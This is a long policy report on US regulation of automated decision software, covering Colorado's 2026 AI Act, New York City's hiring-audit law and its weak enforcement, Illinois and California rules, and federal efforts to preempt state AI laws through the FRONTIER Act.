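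The treatment of home insurers is less clear. Colorado's insurance division has written detailed rules only for life, car and health insurers, and a home insurer might not count as subject to the insurance statute's requirements until the division writes more. The attorney general's August draft includes an example in which an insurer must explain why a program denied a home insurance claim, so his office evidently expects the general law to apply to some insurers. The 2026 Act also exempts health plans and most health care providers from its main duties, except when they act as employers.

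### The rules and the start date

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. His office filed the first draft on August 11 and promised a revision by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revision came on October 6, and the office held a hearing on October 26.

Business groups and consumer advocates disagree about when a program has materially influenced a decision. The October draft presumes material influence if the program's output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw the output and the outcome matched it. In Elena's case, the landlord could rebut the presumption by showing that the agent had independently reviewed substantial information about her.

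Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because an agent who would have rejected Elena anyway would also fall under the presumption. That is true, but only the landlord has evidence of how its agent decided. Without a presumption, companies could avoid the law by saying that a person made the final decision, as insurers often do when regulators ask about their AI. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

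The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw rightly points out that this statement is not binding. Weiser's term also ends in January, so a successor will decide how to enforce the law.

The law can take effect on January 1, but nobody will be able to enforce most of it for some time. The April court order covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, and it protects every company, not only xAI. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask the court to block the law, and had not done so by November 16. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

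Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI files on January 28 and the court rules on March 31. The attorney general could then act only on violations after April 14. Elena's landlord would never face a penalty under the law for ignoring it in February, because only the attorney general can enforce the duties to explain and reconsider. The provisions on shared fault and contracts do not depend on his enforcement, so they should apply from January 1.

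xAI will probably have to change its case. The 2026 Act has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exception, which were the targets of the equal protection claims. The Justice Department entered the case under a statute that lets it join equal protection suits, so without such a claim its place in the case would be harder to defend. xAI could still object to the disclosures and to the law's reach outside Colorado.

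Even without the court order, enforcement might be modest. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law, assuming the work would require less than half of a full-time position.

### What other states did

Colorado's 2024 law closely resembled a Connecticut bill that died that spring after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, arguing that it would burden small firms and that existing laws already protected consumers.

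Texas began with a bill much like Colorado's but passed a narrower law in June 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparity between groups does not by itself prove intent. If Elena had applied for an apartment in Houston, the mistaken eviction record would not have broken this law, because nobody intended the mistake.

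Connecticut passed its own AI law in 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that, since October 1, Connecticut employers that give official notice of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether the layoffs involved AI. Colorado's general law has no such requirement. Some states and cities have separate rules for hiring software.

California's privacy agency instead wrote rules on automated decisions under the state's existing privacy law, and they also apply from January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the two states use similar terms but cover different companies and decisions. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado also covers insurance and essential government services.

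A large property company might use the same screening program in Denver and Sacramento. California's rules apply only if the program substantially replaces human judgment, so they would not apply if the Sacramento agent understands the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide. Colorado's law would cover the same agent's decision in Denver if the score affected it. California's rules would usually not apply to a small landlord, because they cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle personal information on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

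The duties also come at different times. Where California's rules apply, the company must explain the program before using it and generally offer a way to opt out or appeal to a person. Colorado requires most of the explanation only after someone has received a bad result. A company can obey both states by giving California's notice first and Colorado's explanation afterwards. The cost comes from working out which systems each state covers and keeping two sets of procedures.

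Some of the inconsistency is between Colorado's own laws. FPF, a privacy think tank, asked the attorney general to reconcile the new Act's definitions, notices and consumer rights with those in the Colorado Privacy Act. A single legislature, including Congress, can produce overlapping rules.

### Learning or giving up

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that Colorado learned from a mistake before it did any harm. The state passed an ambitious law, scheduled it to start nearly two years later, listened to objections and kept the parts that many businesses and consumer groups could accept. No company had to dismantle a compliance programme that regulators had already approved, and the new law still gives Elena more rights than she would have in Texas.

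But Colorado learned only from arguments about the law, because no company ever had to comply with it. Nobody knows what the yearly assessments would have cost, how many biased programs they would have found, or whether landlords would have responded by adjusting scores by race, as the Justice Department feared. Another state considering the 2024 text has only predictions from both sides. Virginia and Texas had also decided against it before it could have produced results.

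The old law might not have produced much public evidence either. Companies would have kept their assessments, and the attorney general could have requested them but would not have had to publish them. A trial with a few large landlords could have answered some of these questions at less cost than a law for the whole economy. The twelve states testing the NAIC's AI questionnaire have taken a similar approach.

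The new law makes it easier to count enforcement actions than to measure discrimination. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has given time to fix a violation, but this duty expires at the start of 2030. The law does not require landlords or employers to report whom their programs reject.

The August draft would require deployers to record every human review and whether the reviewer overruled the program. If the attorney general collected these records, he could compare how often reviewers reverse different programs' decisions. A high rate would be a warning about a program, but like the appeal figures for health insurers, it would cover only people who asked for a review.

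## Audits and notices for hiring software

No company ever had to comply with Colorado's 2024 Act, but New York City has enforced a narrower law on hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers to have some of this software tested for bias every year and to publish the results. Researchers and state auditors have since examined how employers responded and how well the city enforced the law.

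### What the city requires

The law covers programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a program meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

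*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, explains what an employer must do if a program qualifies as such a tool. The employer must have an independent auditor test the program before its first use and every year afterward. The auditor cannot have helped develop the program or have a financial interest in the employer or the developer. The employer must then publish a summary that gives the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

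At least ten business days before using the program, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use it and which qualifications or characteristics the program will assess. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law, but the employer need not offer everyone a human review.

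All these duties fall on the employer, even if it rents the program from a developer. Breaking the law can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the audit has no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a program that does badly on it, as long as the employer obeys other discrimination laws.

### Computing an impact ratio

The main statistic in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The figures below are invented.

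| Group | Applicants | Advanced to interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 96 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |

Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer discriminated. Every ratio in the table is above 0.8.

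Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their race. The audit would report how many there were but leave them out of the ratios. If 50 were white and the program advanced 25 of them, while 50 were Black and it advanced 10, the true rate for Black applicants would be 94 out of 250, or 37.6 per cent. Including these applicants would lower the ratio to 0.75. The city does not let auditors estimate missing race data, although Colorado's draft test for life insurers would have used such estimates.

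When a program scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 55 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants did, the ratio is 0.82. But an employer that interviews only the top tenth might select 12 per cent of the white applicants and 8 per cent of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. The published ratio would still be 0.82 because it is based on the median, not the employer's actual cutoff.

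The ratio also does not show whether human recruiters would have been fairer, or why a gap exists. One group may have had more relevant experience, or the program may have favoured something unrelated to the job. The audits cover only race and sex. The first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that rejected all older applicants, and an audit under this law would not have tested for that.

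### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits and notices as a diligent job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers had added employers they already knew had published audits, so the share among all the city's employers may have been lower.

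The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a program, or may have decided that its program falls outside the definition. It may have posted the audit where the students did not find it, and it can lawfully send its notices by email. Or it may be breaking the law because it doesn't know the law exists, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They emailed the employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

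Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published results were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring programs, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why.

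Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, later collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. *Auditing the Audits*, their paper, found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low. The second study also covered more employers and a longer period.

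The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. Employers may pool their records with those of other companies using the same program, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. About 16 per cent of the audits used test data instead of real applicants' records. Some of these gave fictitious applicants random scores, which would tend to produce similar rates for every group however the program treated real people.

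*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to the city's rules, which leave auditors to work out how to get access to a program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A published audit can therefore comply with the law and still reveal little about how an employer treats applicants.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. But the notice may be the only way an applicant learns that a program is involved, so an employer that illegally sends no notice also makes a complaint less likely.

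The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

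The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence, their data and where companies posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

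The 17 were only potential violations, so the city may have missed fewer actual violations than that. But all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the city's review could not have found an employer that had failed to publish a required audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to explain how to complain, train its staff, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the software, but it would not commit to looking for violators without a complaint, investigating all 17 potential violations, or finding out why so few people complain. Wright and colleagues had thought the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's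 staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and could gain from tougher enforcement.

Since then the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The extra staff would be most useful for finding employers that wrongly published nothing.

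### Who decides whether the law applies

In New York City, an employer's duties can depend on how much weight it gives to a hiring program's score. Two companies in Manhattan might use the same program to score job applicants after an interview. If one gives the score 40 per cent of the weight in its decision, the interview 35 per cent and references 25 per cent, it must commission an audit, publish it and notify applicants. The other, which gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 35 per cent, has none of these duties unless it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. An applicant rejected by both cannot see the weights, and neither company has to explain its reading of the law to the city.

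Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to decide that they are exempt. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish. An employer that wrongly publishes nothing for a year risks a fine of up to $547,500 for a single continuing violation, but only if the city finds out. The published audits are therefore likely to make hiring software look fairer than it is.

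Some employers have avoided the issue by giving up the software, even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Critics can fairly call this a drawback if the programs were useful and no more biased than the recruiters who replaced them. Wright and colleagues take a more positive view of how the law prompts companies to ask whether they need such tools, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether abandoning them reduces discrimination. They suggest requiring employers to report results for human reviewers too.

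Gerchick and colleagues mainly propose extending the audit requirement to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer gives it. Both Manhattan companies would then need an audit. The researchers also want employers to send their audits to a public collection and keep old ones available, because some companies have replaced an audit with a newer one at the same web address.

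Business groups tend to oppose broad definitions. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to a set of new AI bills before the city council, arguing that they would catch routine software, hold companies to standards that did not yet exist and add to a confusing patchwork of rules. These bills were separate from Local Law 144, but the objection about routine software also applies to widening that law, because a simple spreadsheet that ranks applicants by typing speed might then need an annual audit.

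A broad definition would be easier to apply, however, because a company would not have to work out which factor weighed most. Alternatively, the city could keep the current definition and require any employer that uses scoring software but claims an exemption to file a short explanation. Filing would cost much less than an audit and would help the department decide which employers to check.

### Illinois and California

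Illinois changed its civil rights law to cover AI in employment from January 1, 2026. The statute's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, according to Gage, Evans and colleagues in *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (2026). ISACo's *Navigating the Future of Fair Hiring* (2026) reports that the state's draft rules would have required employers to give notice whenever they used AI to "influence or facilitate" a decision. Under that wording, the second Manhattan company would have had to notify applicants if it were in Chicago.

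Illinois also prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using zip codes as a proxy for one, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Your AI in HR Must-Do List*. The ban covers hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. People can file a charge with the state or go to court, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, whereas Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue. But Illinois does not require a yearly audit or the publication of any results.

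Illinois's notice requirement is unsettled. In May 2026 the state proposed that notices describe how the employer uses AI and what kinds of data it considers. It temporarily withdrew the proposal in June, so employers must still give notice but have no rules on what the notice must contain, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

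California's Civil Rights Council rules, which took effect in October 2025, apply existing employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. They are separate from the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. The council's rules do not require an audit, but an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, and its response to the results can count for or against it in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to test their software and fix problems, though they do not have to publish the results.

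California and Illinois thus avoided two weaknesses in New York's design, the narrow definition and the lack of any consequence for a bad result. They also left out the public audit, which was its most useful feature for researchers. No measured effects on hiring are known yet in either state. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing attention from California's regulators. A study like Cornell's would not work in either state, because employers have no audits to post. Most of the evidence will probably come from complaints and lawsuits, which depend on rejected applicants suspecting that software played a part.

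## Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

New York City, Illinois and California each regulate hiring software differently, and a company that recruits in all three places must follow all three sets of rules. Since 2025, President Donald Trump and some members of Congress have tried to replace such rules with a national one. They have used a budget bill, an executive order, a proposed statement on consumer protection law and a bipartisan bill on the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026, none of these had displaced a state law on consequential decisions.

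### The moratorium of 2025

The first and broadest attempt was a clause in that year's federal budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to use. The term "automated decision systems" would have covered most of the software that scores tenants, job applicants and borrowers. As an act of Congress, the moratorium would have had full legal force, and Colorado's 2024 Act could not have taken effect while it lasted.

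In the Senate, supporters tied the clause to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who works on children's online safety, negotiated a compromise that shortened the pause to five years, then abandoned it within 24 hours, according to the IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She told colleagues on July 1, 2025, that the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". She listed failed federal bills on privacy and AI and said the states had passed such laws instead.

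The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because the clause's supporters had little reason to go on record for it once the compromise had collapsed. But the opposition crossed party lines. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans in Congress had objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

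### What the president could do without Congress

In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On December 11, he signed Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). An executive order can instruct federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws. The agencies can use only the powers Congress has given them, so the effect of each instruction depends on which agency receives it.

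| Agency | Trump's instruction | Effect on a state AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | None unless a judge rules against the law |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws and deny those states some broadband money | None, but the state may lose the money |
| All agencies with discretionary grants | Consider giving grants only to states that do not pass or enforce such laws | A state might agree to stop enforcing its law while it receives the grant |
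| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | Could displace conflicting laws, but only within the commission's existing powers |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws on AI outputs | None until a court agrees |

The order's funding condition applies only to money from the broadband expansion programme that does not pay for building networks. A state can keep its AI law by giving up its share of that money. It could also sue, since Congress controls federal spending and the order limits the condition to what federal law allows. The task force's work is clearer so far, because the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026.

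Trump also asked two advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI. He did not exempt hiring, lending, housing or insurance, although the advisers could add other exemptions. In the order, he criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name, so he evidently had consequential decisions in mind.

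The White House published a nonbinding framework for legislation in March 2026. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, produced the first legislative text for a national framework, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* notes that her draft and the White House's framework both aim to avoid a patchwork of state laws and protect minors, but differ on preemption and companies' liability. Even Republicans who wanted a national rule had not agreed on how much state law it should displace.

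MultiState reports that the administration also pressed Republican allies directly in states such as Florida and Utah. State legislators might take this pressure more seriously than a recommendation to Congress, although neither changes the law.

### The deception argument

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed the policy statement that Trump had ordered. The FTC argues that customers generally use AI systems to get accurate predictions and recommendations, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. A company that steers its system away from accuracy for an undisclosed purpose may therefore deceive them, which federal law forbids. If a state law requires this steering, a company cannot obey both laws. The FTC (2026) concluded that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal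 regulatory scheme".

The commission voted 2–0 to publish the proposed statement and took comments until July 31. The statement would be guidance, not a regulation, so a court could ignore it. A company might still cite it when challenging a state law, and a cautious company might hesitate to adjust a biased program.

However, the argument depends on developers concealing how they adjust their systems. Suppose the developer of a résumé-screening program changes its scoring to narrow a gap between Black and white applicants, as a state requires, and discloses the change to every employer that rents the program. The developer has misled nobody and can obey both the state and federal laws. The laws would conflict only if the state also forbade the developer to disclose the change, or if a court decided that the adjustment was deceptive even when disclosed.

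Many state rules also do not require companies to change a program's outputs. New York City requires an audit and a notice, and Colorado's 2026 Act requires an explanation and a human review. The FTC cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of a law that seemed to coerce companies into changing outputs, but Colorado had repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nearly seven weeks earlier.

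Consumer and digital rights groups asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. EPIC (2026) argued that complying with a consumer protection law is not deception, and that the commission has no power to preempt such laws. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

### Why insurance rules are harder to displace

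The McCarran-Ferguson Act gives state insurance regulators an additional defence, because it stops a general federal statute from overriding a state law on the business of insurance. The agencies acting on Trump's order must rely on existing statutes, and neither the FTC Act nor the communications laws specifically concern insurance. The FTC Act is especially weak here because McCarran-Ferguson applies it to insurance only where the states do not regulate. The FTC's statement would therefore be of little help to the insurer that refused the Milwaukee nurse if the insurer claimed that Wisconsin's rules made it distort its underwriting program.

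McCarran-Ferguson also blocks the task force from arguing that state insurance laws burden interstate commerce. Courts sometimes strike down state laws on that ground even when Congress has not legislated on the subject, and the order directs the task force to bring such claims. But Congress declared in 1945 that its silence is no barrier to state regulation of insurance. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that declaration a year later to uphold a South Carolina tax that only out-of-state insurers paid.

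The McCarran-Ferguson defence does not cover other constitutional claims. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that an Alabama tax favouring local insurers could violate equal protection, despite McCarran-Ferguson. The Justice Department has already challenged Colorado's general AI law on equal protection grounds, and it could bring a similar claim against the state's insurance statute, which concerns disparities between racial groups. McCarran-Ferguson also might not stop the administration from denying a state broadband money because of its insurance rules.

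Congress could remove the defence by stating in a new moratorium that it applied to the business of insurance.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. The draft focused on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, and would have required their developers to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits.

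Section 121 would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, states would have kept laws that apply to everyone, common-law remedies, and rules on how people use or deploy AI. The preemption would have ended after three years.

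The draft's clearest targets were laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But the term "development" could cover other laws too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also displace a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* said the draft would largely preserve state authority over deployment, but questioned where the line between development and deployment would fall.

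In July the sponsors replaced the draft's preemption clause with a narrower one in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prevents a state or city from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects:

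- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification concerning those risks;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. This definition does not cover a program that unfairly rejects thousands of tenants, even though such a program does great harm.

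Section 9(c) preserves state rules on the use or deployment of AI "by deployers or users", including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. New York City could still require employers to commission audits, Colorado could still make landlords explain refusals, and California could still require health insurers to have a clinician decide denials. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, confirms that the sponsors had the three states' frontier safety laws in mind.

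Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no end date and drops the express protection for common-law remedies. Negligence law probably falls within the exception for generally applicable laws because it applies to everyone, but courts can read even an explicit savings clause narrowly, as in *Geier*.

### A documentation rule for hiring software

Suppose Illinois required the developer of a résumé-screening program to give each employer a document describing the program's training data, known limitations and selection rates by race and sex. The document would help an employer decide whether to rent the program, but the duty to provide it would fall on the developer, whom section 9(b) is meant to protect.

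The rule would probably survive. It imposes a substantive obligation on a developer, but that obligation concerns fair hiring, not catastrophic risk, so Section 9(b) would not apply even if the program ran on a frontier model.

The developer's best counterargument is that section 9(c) lets states regulate deployers only "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. The Illinois rule appears to fail this condition because it requires a developer to describe training and test results.

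However, Section 9(b) preempts only state rules on the three listed subjects, so failing to qualify for a savings clause does not by itself make a rule preempted. The developer would have to persuade a court that the condition shows that Congress meant to keep states out of model development altogether. That reading is weak, but it could support a lawsuit. Congress could prevent the argument by adding that states may regulate developers on every other subject.

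The bill would be more likely to displace an incident-reporting rule. If Illinois required the developer to tell the state whenever it found that its program discriminated, the developer might argue that the rule concerns reporting of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The bill's definitions of the other two subjects refer to catastrophic risk, but this phrase does not. Its examples, such as stolen model weights and loss of control, suggest that Congress would not mean biased hiring scores. A judge would probably read the phrase that way, but clearer drafting would remove the doubt.

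The same rules would have fared differently under the earlier proposals.

| State or local rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer must have its hiring program audited | Probably blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| A developer must document a hiring program for employers | Probably blocked | Uncertain | Probably allowed |
| A developer must publish its plan for catastrophic risks | Probably blocked | Blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date |

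The Future of Privacy Forum identified the uncertainty in the middle column as a problem in the June draft. Many state laws put duties on both developers and deployers, or require documents before anyone uses a system in employment. A judge could treat the Illinois document requirement as a rule on development because the document describes training, or as a rule on distribution because the developer supplies it with the product.

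Illinois could avoid most of these questions by forbidding employers to use a hiring program unless they had obtained the document. The duty would then fall on the deployer, as it does on insurers under Guideline 48, and a developer that refused to supply the document would lose its Illinois customers. This would work less well for an employer that builds its own program, because the bill counts any company that builds or owns a model for internal use as a developer, but Illinois could still regulate how that employer used the program.

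### The case for one national rule

In his order, Trump argued that state regulation "creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He also objected that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders", and linked both complaints to a race with foreign adversaries. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, also presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork, and quotes him promising developers "clear rules of the road".

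The argument about interstate markets is strongest for companies that build general AI models. A developer trains a model once and sells access to it everywhere, so if two states have incompatible rules on training, the model could be unlawful in at least one of them. But a landlord choosing a tenant for a Denver apartment already follows Colorado's laws on leases, deposits and evictions, and insurers have used different credit models in different states. For decisions like these, different state rules raise the cost of doing business but seldom make it impossible.

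Small firms have a more general complaint, that differing state laws burden them more than their larger rivals. A two-person company that sells a tenant-scoring program in ten states must read ten sets of rules. A rival with 10,000 employees must read the same rules but can spread the expense over far more sales. States can reduce this burden by exempting small companies, but Colorado dropped its exemption when it replaced the 2024 Act, so a startup cannot count on being exempt in every state.

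Large states can also influence policy elsewhere without passing laws that reach beyond their borders. If California required documentation for hiring software, a developer might find it simplest to prepare the same document for customers in Houston. Texans would then get part of a policy that their own legislature had considered and rejected. They could fairly object on democratic grounds if the rule changed the product itself, but the objection is weaker when a company can follow different procedures in different places, as the property company with offices in Denver and Sacramento could.

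Preemption would also give businesses less relief than its supporters sometimes imply. eWeek notes that companies using AI would still need inventories, vendor documents and risk reviews. Under the FRONTIER Act, the tenant-scoring company would still have to read ten sets of rules, because none of those rules concerns catastrophic risk.

### The replies from the states and consumer groups

The states' best reply is still Blackburn's 2025 complaint that Congress had a chance to regulate AI in the private market and did not take it. Blocking state laws would have left people with whatever protection older laws provided, as is already the case for the stroke patient in a self-funded health plan.

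States with Republican-majority legislatures have continued to act on this view. Alabama, Georgia, Iowa and Utah all passed laws on AI in health coverage in 2026, after Trump signed his order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against. In Congress, Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

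The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, wants Congress to set strong minimum standards and let states go further as new harms appear. It warns that overriding state authority could entrench the industry's power. Minimum standards would preserve state protections but would not give companies the uniformity they want, since they would still have to check each state for stricter rules.

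The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) argues that Congress does not need to impose uniformity because state insurance regulators already coordinate. Its Model Bulletin and AI questionnaire partly support that argument, but many states have not adopted the bulletin. The NAIC also has a stake in the question, since its members would lose authority to a federal regulator. The argument is stronger for insurance than for hiring or housing, where no association of state regulators has a comparable record.

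These replies are most persuasive against the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with anything similar. They are less persuasive against the FRONTIER Act, which creates federal duties on the subjects it takes from the states and lets state attorneys general help enforce them.

### Congress after the midterms

Trahan's alliance with Obernolte divided Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the June draft, and that some in the party preferred sweeping regulation to compromise with Republicans. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by September,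 Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything on AI before the elections except a weak measure on electricity costs.

Talks in the Senate also stalled. In November, after the elections, Trahan called for a federal floor, although section 9 of her own bill sets a ceiling on its three subjects. Changing that ceiling to a floor would let California demand more from frontier developers than Congress does, and would remove much of what the industry stands to gain from the bill.

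Democrats are set to control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this to leave the patchwork of state AI laws in place, though it could bring a federal standard. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

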